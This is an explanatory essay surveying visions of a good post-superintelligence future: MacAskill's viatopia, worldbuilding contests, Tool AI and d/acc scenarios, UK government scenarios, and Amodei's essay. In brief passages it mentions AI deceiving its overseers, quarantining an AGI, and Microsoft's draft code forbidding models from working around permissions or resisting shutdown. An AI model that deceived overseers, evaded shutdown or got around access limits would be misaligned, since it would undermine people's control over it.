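MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, describes a viatopia as a waystation, a society likely to go on to a near-best future even if nobody there yet knows what that future would be. The name means "by way of this place". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where to go but can climb to higher ground and look around. A viatopia need not involve any pause. The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia might be, and he mentions Nozick's framework of many communities as another.

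A footnote defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better. The probabilities are the ones a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 95 and a 40% chance of one worth 5 has an expected value of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59, so it is a viatopia. A rich and peaceful society that is certain to reach a future worth 40 is not a viatopia, though most people would probably rather live in it.

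The present world scores 8 on MacAskill's working numbers. Someone who accepts his 80% chance of survival but thinks free and prosperous futures are 90% as good as possible would get 72, and should conclude that we already live in a viatopia. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that if this common-sense view is correct, the concept isn't very interesting, because we will probably get there anyway. The case for aiming at viatopia therefore depends on the narrow-target argument.

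The definition doesn't always match the description. A society with a 45% chance of extinction and a 55% chance of the best outcome would score 55 and qualify, but few people would call it on track. MacAskill offers a different test for those who reject numerical values. It requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. The society that scored 59 would fail this test, because 60% is not a very high probability.

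Defining the best outcome by a percentile also makes the standard depend on today's odds. Suppose that futures worth 100 have only a 1 in 20,000 chance today, and that the next best are worth 10 and much more likely. The 99.99th percentile is then 10, and a society certain to reach 6 is a viatopia, even though it will miss 94% of the possible value. MacAskill's footnote gives people with different moral theories a common standard, but nobody could use it to measure an actual society.

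### Popper and protopia

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other ways of deciding what future to aim for. One is utopianism, which means working out what an ideal society would be and trying to bring it about. He thinks utopians have a bad record even apart from the atrocities committed in pursuit of utopia, because each generation has been sure of its ideal and later ones have found it appalling.

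The other way is Karl Popper's piecemeal engineering, fixing the most urgent evils one at a time. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that anyone who rebuilds a whole society changes too many things at once to learn which change caused which result. It also requires strong central rule by a few people, who have to ignore or suppress complaints and so don't find out what harm they are doing. The rebuilding takes so long that their successors may want something else. And because there is no rational way to settle a dispute about the ideal society, those in charge are likely to use force. People agree more easily that hunger or unemployment is bad, and if a reform aimed at one of them fails, they can see that and try another.

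The futurist Kevin Kelly later used the word "protopia" for a similar idea, a world that keeps getting slightly better without heading for a final state. MacAskill compares this to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards, without asking whether there is a higher hill elsewhere.

MacAskill accepts much of Popper's case for piecemeal reform but thinks it gives too little help with superintelligence, which would bring many huge problems at once. Governments would have to choose, for example, between hurrying to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and safer. In the forum discussion of MacAskill's essay, a reader called Simon asked when his approach would recommend different actions from Popper's, since a piecemeal reformer would plausibly pursue most of the same goods.

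MacAskill gave his fullest answer in his 80,000 Hours interview with Rob Wiblin, summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026). A protopian sees people dying of diseases that AI could cure, so may want AI as soon as possible. Someone aiming for viatopia might accept a delay, because avoiding lock-in of a very bad future matters more. Wiblin replied that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too.

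Wiblin's reply is stronger than it may seem. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that delaying AI by a year meant it saved none of them, but the delay also cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive today, that cut would save 80 million lives in expectation, so a reformer who counted only people alive today would still accept the delay. The two approaches differ more over dangers that might not hurt anyone for a long time, such as a government that raises living standards while making itself impossible to remove.

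Even there, MacAskill is closer to Popper than he suggests. Popper valued democracy largely because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and his whole method relies on being able to correct mistakes. Ord objects that trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, because there is no second try. A follower of Popper who accepted this would also want to protect society's ability to change course, and might give much of the same advice as MacAskill without calling it a vision.

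### What a viatopia would need

MacAskill adapts an idea from the philosopher John Rawls to describe what would help when the destination is unknown. Rawls's "primary goods" are things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would help a society whatever future it was aiming for. He lists material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

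A society would also need to steer well. MacAskill adds that it should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and let better arguments win over time. Its decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and these arrangements should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

The practical proposals are mostly in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which MacAskill wrote five months earlier. He warns that they aren't deeply vetted, and that many may be misguided or even harmful. Several would make a coup harder. AI systems would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and the armed forces would buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single company could control all of their AI.

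Other proposals would stop early decisions from becoming permanent. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, and MacAskill suggests similar time limits on major new laws and institutions. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later. Limits on claiming resources in space could start only when they mattered, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

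MacAskill also wants to slow any "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress that could begin once AI does most AI research. One idea is for the United States to limit how many power stations it builds each year and see whether China does the same. But he told 80,000 Hours that the pause campaigns he had seen seemed counterproductive, because if companies stopped training new models but kept accumulating chips, progress could be much faster when somebody broke the pause. Another reader of the viatopia essay, Tristan Katz, thought that anyone offering a hopeful vision of superintelligence should say plainly that delay comes first. People who want the same waystation can therefore disagree about whether to campaign for a pause.

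They can also disagree about how concentrated power should be. Suppose the future will be good only if two decisions both go right. If two groups make one decision each, and each has an independent 50% chance of getting it right, both will succeed 25% of the time. Now suppose a single ruler makes both decisions, with a 40% chance of getting both right and a 60% chance of getting both wrong. The ruler is worse at each decision but produces a good future more often. *How to Make the Future Better* concedes that one decision-maker could be better for this reason. Many people who worry about existential risk also favour concentrated power, because fewer actors could cause a catastrophe.

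MacAskill nevertheless wants power widely distributed. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection, and that people who win total power tend to be unusually bad, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao were. They also no longer have equals who tell them they are wrong. These are good reasons, but they depend on beliefs about rulers, so someone who accepted the definition of viatopia but expected a wiser ruler could favor concentrating power.

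### Would we know one if we saw it?

David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's best answer is that we often know what is useful before we know what it is for, as with a teenager who gets an education before choosing a career. This answer works well for scientific knowledge or avoiding war, but less well for the distribution of power, where people who want to keep the future open disagree about how to do it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his questions about viatopia matter more than his current answers, which keep changing.

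Simon suggested relying on markets. Governments would prevent anyone from monopolising superintelligence and tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge without anybody designing it. Ord replied that this doesn't follow from economic theory. An ideal market reaches a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that could mean a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion. Markets can reach the best outcome if someone first redistributes wealth in the right way, but then the good result may be due mostly to the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, so even this seemingly neutral process depends on a view about fairness.

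The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts the plan to let better arguments win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical background to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse. People also use moral views to gain status, and they lose status if they admit it. Dai wants a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

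MacAskill doesn't expect everyone to agree either, so he puts most hope in bargaining. This partly answers Dai, since a minority with the right values needs only to keep some power and be free to trade. But the minority still has to find those values, and MacAskill says threats are his biggest worry about a bargaining system.

A viatopia would also have to make some things hard to change. Wiblin compared it to a constitutional convention, where people who disagree about policy can still agree on how to decide. MacAskill liked the comparison and said the US Constitution fixed a system that allows debate and change, which is very different from giving one family absolute power. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's earlier version of this idea, that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

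The convention is an awkward example because in 1787, the year the London committee began its campaign, the delegates in Philadelphia barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause. An open-minded framework also isn't neutral. Some religious believers think it would be wrong even to consider abandoning their faith, and a society built to keep every question open would ask them to live by someone else's values.

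### Leaving the question to an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed in 2004 that an AI should estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then look for wishes that many people strongly shared and few strongly opposed. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey published in 2026, stresses that Yudkowsky intended this process only to begin a transition to whatever humanity wanted next, not to impose a final answer. It would need strong agreement to take an action, but much less to rule out one that people would regret. If it found no agreement, it was supposed to stop visibly. A "Last Judge" could also veto the result.

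Suppose that, after extrapolation, 60% of people strongly wanted to settle other galaxies and 40% strongly opposed it. Under Yudkowsky's procedure, the AI should then do nothing about other galaxies. In MacAskill's preferred compromise, the two groups would negotiate and might agree to settle some galaxies and leave others alone. Yudkowsky's procedure is more cautious here, but people would have to trust that the AI had predicted their wishes correctly.

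According to the survey, nobody could easily tell an accurate extrapolation of people's wishes from one that was subtly different. The programmers would also have to decide whose wishes count, including whether to consult animals or digital minds, and each choice could produce a very different future. Yudkowsky's plan therefore leaves less to the AI than it first appears to, because people must specify the procedure in advance.

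Viatopia leaves more of the decisions to people than Yudkowsky's process does. They could use AI as an adviser and would be free to stop listening to it. The two plans could still be compatible, since a long reflection might end with a decision to run Yudkowsky's process, and by then people might know how to check it.

### Destinations, processes and the missing transition

The survey sorts hopeful visions partly by whether they describe a destination or a process. The "cosmic bargain", for example, is a destination because it settles who gets what. Humanity accepts a limited part of the universe from its more powerful AI successors in return for survival. Viatopia and the long reflection are processes, which the survey calls "generators". Both describe conditions under which people could make good decisions, and leave the result open.

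If we don't know what to aim for, a process is a safer goal than a fixed outcome, because people can correct it as they learn. But it is harder to tell whether a process has succeeded. Anyone could check whether humanity had received its share of a cosmic bargain, but people in a supposed viatopia could go on believing they were on track while their values slowly narrowed. The survey finds no good answer to what would stop this drift or who would decide that the reflection was finished.

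Its other main finding is that most of these visions describe a stable world but skip the transition to it, when AI is becoming much more powerful, institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and control is still contested. For example, abundance might eventually make people less inclined to fight, but the prospect of it could first set off a final struggle for advantage. Choices made during the transition would determine which of the visions remained possible.

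This is one writer's judgement of a literature that comes almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism and analytic philosophy, but it fits the proposals here. Ord's first stage is to become safe, and Stocker's objection is about how to do that. MacAskill says more about the transition, but he gives a long list of possible actions, including time limits on treaties and protections against coups, without an order or a timetable. The survey suggests speeding up tools that help people forecast, negotiate and check whether others are keeping their promises, since nearly every vision would need them. The author favours a world of many independent communities, protected by technology that makes defence easier than attack, but says this preference would change if such technology could not be ready in time.

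## Written scenarios of a good future with AI

Two projects have tried to describe how the world could reach a good future with AI, which most hopeful visions leave out. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, offered prizes for a hopeful picture of 2045 and a history of how the world got there. In August 2025, the Foresight Institute's programme on existential hope published AI Pathways, two scenarios that run to 2035.

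### A timeline to 2045

Worldbuilding means imagining a detailed, consistent world, as novelists and film studios do to give their stories a setting. The Future of Life Institute held a contest that asked people to do this for our own future. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries entered, and the judges picked 20 finalists.

Entrants had to supply a timeline with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year from 2022 to 2045. They also wrote two stories about a day in 2045, made a piece of art or music, and answered questions about their world, including how wealth was distributed and how AGI had been kept under control. The entries were therefore far more detailed than the descriptions Karnofsky's survey respondents saw or MacAskill's account of viatopia.

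The ground rules settled much of the ending in advance. In every entry, by 2045:

- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power.
- There has been no major war or other global catastrophe.
- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

These are the hardest parts of getting through the arrival of AGI, and entrants had to take them as given. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* explains that the organisers fixed the ending to make people concentrate on how the world had avoided wars and catastrophes.

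Some readers of the announcement thought the rules contradicted each other. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and didn't believe that three familiar powers could still be in balance after five years of AGI. An organiser replied that the change might not happen that fast, since forecasters on Metaculus gave about a 20% chance that it would take more than five years. By that forecast, the rules could be satisfied, but they assumed the less likely case.

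Another reader worried about wishful thinking. If somebody had asked for hopeful stories about COVID in January 2020, many people would have made the virus less infectious than it was, or masks more effective. A government that planned from those stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the virus. Similarly, an entrant could make AGI safe by assuming it is easy to control. The reader advised entrants to keep the facts realistic and put the optimism into what people do about them, however difficult that might be.

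### Two ways to avoid disaster

Mako Yass, a New Zealander, entered partly because others called the rules impossible, and won first prize with *To Light*. On the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast, he describes how his world makes AI safe. Researchers learn to find and decode the knowledge stored inside an AI system. They can then question the system without it knowing, so it has no reason to lie. Yass hopes that if a test showed that a new system expected humans to die out within 50 years of its release, the shock would push governments to form a global alliance to develop AGI safely.

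In Yass's story, virtual reality makes the alliance easier to build. By 2037, the average user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, wearing what look like ordinary glasses, so researchers can meet people from other countries and companies as easily as their own colleagues. Yass concedes that the alliance would be very difficult to create and that the world probably couldn't do it yet.

*Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, won a second prize. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner summarises the scenario's history in three steps. First, governments learn to make better decisions by using AI research tools, prediction markets (in which people bet on future events) and liquid democracy (in which voters can hand their vote on an issue to someone they trust). Other countries then copy the reforms because the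 reformers' economies grow faster. Finally, these more capable governments recognise the danger of misaligned AI and agree on a plan to deal with it. Notes by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, add that American and Chinese military AI systems react to each other along the way and start a brief war that sinks a few ships.

In *To Light*, a frightening discovery changes what governments do, while in *Peace Through Prophecy* governments improve first and can then respond to a warning. Yass's version could happen faster, but it depends on whether researchers can reliably read what an AI knows. Nobody can choose whether that is possible, and Yass thinks it could be very hard with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Wagner's version depends more on what people do, and a single city could try some of the reforms next year. But a government that makes better decisions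 could also get better at winning an arms race. In 1946, the American and Soviet governments both knew what an atomic bomb could do and still couldn't agree on how to control it.

Researchers at two Cambridge centres created a third winning world, *Meraki*. As CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes it, a network of AI systems run from a supercomputer under Antarctica administers much of society. A United Nations agency, itself created by an AI system, makes sure that the network takes account of many cultures' values. The researchers credit the good outcome less to this agency than to a large increase in funding for AI alignment from the late 2020s.

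All three worlds include international cooperation on AI safety. The contest asked every entrant how their world had avoided an AI arms race and kept AGI safe, so this similarity is not very informative.

### An entrant who doubted the ending

*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, describes a future where people keep AGI safe by barely using it. The only AGI, called Siren, is quarantined at Google's AI company DeepMind, where it has produced some music and a few books. Even people who only listen to the music must be carefully screened. More limited AI systems run most of the economy, and people live in separate media bubbles and can't agree on what is real.

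Michael Vassar, the main author, discussed this world on another episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in the story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. He also thought it more than 70% likely that the society he described would fall apart well before that point.

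The rules were partly to blame, because they required AGI by 2040 and Vassar's main reason for hope was that it would take longer. The readers who objected to the announcement had the opposite complaint, that everything would change too quickly after AGI for the rules to hold.

A detailed timeline is also very unlikely to come true as written. A full timeline has 48 events, and if each had a 90% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 0.6% chance. The organisers had said that worldbuilding is not prediction, so this isn't a fault in the entries. But somebody who wanted to act on a timeline would need to know which events mattered.

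### Reasoning backward

One way to work out how to reach a desired future is backcasting, which means starting from that future and reasoning backward to the steps that would lead to it. Forecasters instead start from the present and ask what will probably happen next.

Suppose the goal is a 2045 in which no country has raced to build AGI. Governments might then need a way to inspect each other's data centres by 2038. They would have to agree by 2034 on what inspectors may see, and engineers would have to invent a way by about 2030 to check what a computer is doing without exposing company secrets. Somebody would therefore have to fund that research now. This is the only step that has to be decided today, and it would be useful in many other futures too.

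In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, one of the contest's organisers, compares society to a person with long-term goals. He thinks people with a goal will get closer to it than people without one, though he doesn't expect anyone to end up living in one of the imagined worlds.

Backcasting can show that a step is needed without showing that anyone can take it. The American consultants of 1946 had a clear goal and a sensible first step, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to take it.

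### Tool AI

Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both AI Pathways scenarios after interviewing more than twenty experts, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped define existential eucatastrophe in 2015. The Foresight Institute presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism and does not endorse either.

The first scenario describes a world of *Tool AI*, powerful and controllable systems that help people do things but do not pursue goals on their own. For example, a tool might predict which of a thousand molecules would make a good drug and leave a chemist to decide which to test. An AI agent could instead order the ingredients, run the tests and choose the next thousand molecules itself. The scenario explores whether tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI without the danger of building it.

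Tool AI is slower than agents because work has to wait for the chemist. Erkers discusses this trade-off between speed and safety in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). If an agent can finish in an hour what takes a person with a tool all day, a company that uses only tools will lose business to one that uses agents. Tool AI would therefore probably need laws that limit agents, or that make their owners pay for enough of the harm the agents do to remove the advantage.

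Cheap tools could still put people out of work. One response in the scenario is for national and regional funds to own shares in AI infrastructure, robots and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. A reader of the Foresight Institute's announcement liked this because people without wages could keep some income and influence as owners.

The scenario reports that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised the same reader, whose poll of users of the same forum had drawn only one vote out of 39 for banning AI agents. The project replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution. The poll had implied a permanent ban, whereas a temporary one would let people build AGI later, when they were better prepared. That may explain much of the difference, but people who agree to help describe a Tool AI future probably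 also like the idea more than most people do.

On this reading, Tool AI is a waystation, like viatopia, but it is easier to recognise because an inspector could check whether a company sells systems that act without approval.

### d/acc and the order of inventions

The second scenario is about *d/acc*, or decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, introduced the term in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Effective accelerationists want faster technological progress in general. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up. He favoured those that make it easier to defend than to attack without putting a central authority in charge of everyone's safety, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

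The "d" can also stand for "differential", after Nick Bostrom's older idea of differential technology development. This means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

Suppose that in ten years any good laboratory will be able to design a pandemic virus, and that strong defences are fifteen years away. If each year in between carries a 2% risk of disaster, the risk over the five-year gap is about 10%. Getting the defences three years sooner cuts it to about 4%, and so does delaying the virus technology by three years. Changing the timing of technologies in this way is called differential technology development. A libertarian and a socialist could both support it, even if they disagreed about what society should do afterwards.

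Influencing the order in which technologies are invented works less well when the same technology serves attack and defence. Software that finds security flaws can help an owner repair them or a thief exploit them, depending on who uses it first. In such cases, who gets access matters more than the order of invention.

The d/acc scenario describes everyday infrastructure in some detail. Neighbourhoods have their own solar panels and batteries, which earn money by stabilising the main electricity grid and can disconnect from it during a power cut. Local farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. The projects that succeed sell something useful to the existing system instead of trying to leave it. One drawback is that poor communities cannot afford the several days of backup power that rich ones have.

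The reader who commented on Tool AI also doubted some of these details. Batteries are still far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity, and container farms are inefficient if they rely on artificial light. Most scientists would rather specialise than divide their careers between universities, companies and prediction markets, as they do in the scenario. These objections are useful, and the reader could make them only because the scenario includes specific details rather than just a promise of resilience.

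### The scenarios a year later

The Foresight Institute turned some of the milestones into forecasting questions on Metaculus and offered $5,000 to the eight people who contributed the best comments. According to the institute's *AI Pathways*, the competition ended in November 2025, but the questions stay open until 2030. The forecasts could show whether people expect a milestone to be reached, but not whether reaching it would improve the future.

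Tool AI has become harder to achieve since the scenarios came out. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, reports that in March 2024 the best models could finish software tasks of about 4 minutes on their own around half the time. By February 2026, the task length had risen to 12 hours, doubling about every three months. These results are for software and don't show that AI is equally independent at other work. But by late 2026 the strongest public models work as agents, so a government that wanted Tool AI would have to restrict products people already use. This late stage of Collingridge's dilemma has arrived within about a year.

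The evidence for d/acc is more mixed. The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which is the opposite of decentralisation. It also expects slightly less capable models to become cheap and widely available, which would spread power but help attackers as well as defenders. The "d" in d/acc stands for both decentralisation and defence, but its supporters may sometimes have to choose between them.

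### The British government's five futures

*AI Scenarios 2030* itself has a different purpose from either hopeful project. It describes five futures that could happen, whether or not anybody wants them:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, little extra growth, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better than humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide use, considerable job losses, many harms hard to contain |
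| Augmented Growth | As good as most humans at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, many new jobs, people still involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | As good as most humans at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from misaligned AI |

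To develop the office's first set of scenarios in 2023, officials chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty.

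Augmented Growth sounds the most pleasant, but officials don't propose it as a goal, and they give no probabilities for any of the five scenarios. They also leave out anything the British government might do, so that a department can add its own policy and see how it performs in each one. A scheme to retrain office workers, for example, might do well in Augmented Growth but fail in Transformation Economy, where AI does most of the work the trainees hoped to get.

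Stress-testing of this kind can show that a policy is fragile, but not that it leads to a good future, because the department has to define success itself. Backcasting supplies that definition but tends to assume a cooperative world, so it makes sense to use both. Someone who wanted Tool AI could propose licences for powerful agents and then test them against each of the five futures. The licences might work in Augmented Growth, where countries share security standards, but fail in Open Frontier, where capable models are much easier to get.

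### Looking for a decision

One of the Future of Life Institute's four stated aims for the contest was to find ideas for its own policy work. The experiments on imagining better societies had measured only what people intended to do, so a real decision that came from one of the contest's scenarios would be valuable evidence.

The best example is a 2019 exercise in which the institute brought together 40 or 50 people to imagine a future under rules similar to the contest's. Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the group came up with the idea of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act in their user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. The idea led to two published papers, and he doubted that the institute would have thought of it otherwise. The contest announcement adds that several of the Future of Life Institute's policy initiatives began at the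 same event, but does not name them. Both accounts come from people who were promoting a new worldbuilding contest at the time. If they are right, the exercise changed what some researchers worked on, but that is still far from producing a law or a product.

There is no similar example for the 2022 contest or AI Pathways. The two institutes describe podcasts, forecasting questions and a prize for comments, but no law, company policy or grant that resulted from a scenario. Some influence would be hard to trace, such as a reader choosing a different career after reading *To Light*.

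The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the first set of British scenarios to stress-test policies, though its summary doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Those departments already had policies to test, whereas no decision-maker was waiting to use the winning entry in the worldbuilding contest.

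## What AI company leaders promise and what their firms do

Some heads of AI companies have also described the future they hope for, and unlike the winners of the worldbuilding contest, they have AI systems to build or delay. The fullest description is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude.

### A century of biology in ten years

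Amodei uses "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, and it runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what would happen in the 5–10 years after such a system arrived, if everything went right.

| Area | What Amodei hopes for | How sure he is |
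|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | 50–100 years of progress, with 95% less cancer and lifespans of about 150 | His main prediction |
| Neuroscience | Cures for most mental illness | A guess, for the same reasons |
| Poverty | Growth of 20% a year in developing countries, and half of the health benefits reaching the poorest | Hopeful about growth, more confident about health |
| Peace and government | Democracies with a lasting lead over autocracies | Sees no strong reason why AI would favour them |
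| Work and meaning | Some new way of organising the economy | Has no clear answer |

His forecasts rest on what he calls the returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from a smarter biologist. Missing data, chaotic systems, laws and people's habits also limit what intelligence can do.

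Amodei still thinks that more intelligence would speed up biology considerably. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A few people make most of them, sometimes on small budgets, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If the shortage is of talent, millions of AIs working as researchers might make such discoveries ten times as fast.

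The CRISPR story is good evidence that somebody could have had the idea sooner. The fact that the same scientists keep succeeding is less telling, because a first success also brings money, students and equipment.

Some of Amodei's specific forecasts go further than his argument supports. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87% in a century, and the 95% cut he forecasts would take almost 150 years, longer than the century of progress he predicts. In what he calls a dream scenario, growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5–10 years. That growth would raise income from his figure of $2,000 a head to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China is at about $13,000, so even ten years would barely be enough. His lifespan forecast extends a trend from the twentieth century,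 when life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75. As he acknowledges, most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and the next doubling would have to come from slowing ageing.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. If a new drug takes four years of research and six years of trials and approval, AI that makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else cuts the total only from 10 years to 6.4.

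Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes a huge study. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through in about a year, which would bring the total to 1.4 years. This is reasonable for one excellent drug but less convincing for hundreds at once, which would compete for the same hospitals, patients and officials without the urgency of a pandemic. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

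### Who works, who owns and who decides

Amodei is much less definite about how people would live in this world. On meaning, he argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't mind. He enjoys swimming and video games though others are better at them, and he thinks people could still spend years on difficult projects. This is a fair reply to Karnofsky's complaint about half-hearted tennis.

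Amodei finds the economic question harder. While AI does 90% of a job, he argues, the person who does the other 10% becomes more productive and may earn more, but eventually AI will be so good and so cheap that this will no longer be true. For that stage, he mentions a universal basic income, an economy of AI systems that hand out resources to people, and "Whuffie points", a reputation-based currency from a science fiction novel. He thinks nobody has yet done a good job of imagining what should come next.

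The distribution of wealth gets even less attention. In the part on poverty, Amodei puts the subject off until the part on work, where he calls inequality a separate problem and refers readers back to the part on poverty.

Dario Amodei proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead by controlling the supply of chips and other equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that support it, an offer he compares to Atoms for Peace. He says companies and democratic governments must cooperate closely, but he doesn't say who would be in charge of the powerful AI he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" if they disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies in general have no good plan for who holds power after superintelligence, and hope that people and wiser AIs will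 work something out.

Amodei can leave so much open partly because he expects people to agree. He thinks intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy tend to lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that many attempts to imagine a good world reach roughly the same result. Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts about convergence apply here. Nearly everyone wants to cure cancer, but people who share that goal can still disagree about how to divide the wealth that AI produces.

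By 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were saying more about money. In June, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists the economic measures Anthropic proposed alongside the essay, including capital accounts, tax incentives and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take one that pays less.

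OpenAI had published its own blueprint in April, a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposes a public wealth fund that would pay citizens a share of the profits from AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that the paper also proposes building the electricity grid faster and creating a safety net that responds quickly to upheaval. The paper raises the ideas of taxing automated labour and shortening working hours as well. A parliament could debate these familiar policies in a way it could not debate Whuffie points. But OpenAI offers them only to start a conversation, and Gizmodo called the vision vague.

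Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, covers how its models should behave, not how society should be organised. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an AI agent that needs a file it has no permission to open should give up rather than look for a password. The code is narrower than Amodei's vision but far easier to check.

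### Why abundance might make people share

These plans assume that people and governments will agree to share what AI produces. In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, explained why they might. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In Drexler's "Paretotopia", technology creates so much wealth that nearly every group can gain enormously at once. Groups that see this coming should worry less about the size of their share and more about losing the gains altogether.

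Suppose two powers each have half of the world's income, and each values every doubling of its income equally. One considers fighting for a 90% share, which it will win unless the fight ruins the coming growth and leaves it with the income it has today. If the world economy is about to grow by half, fighting is worth up to a 59% risk of ruin. That limit falls to 8% if the economy is about to grow a thousandfold, because sharing would bring the power about ten doublings and winning would add less than one.

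The result depends on extra wealth mattering less as people get richer. A power that valued each extra dollar equally would accept a 44% risk even with thousandfold growth. Moorhouse and MacAskill found the same problem with bargaining over galaxies.

Another difficulty is that growth can't create more of some status goods, such as first place or a holy city on a particular site. If a government mainly wants to be stronger than its rival, thousandfold growth split equally between them doesn't give it that advantage.

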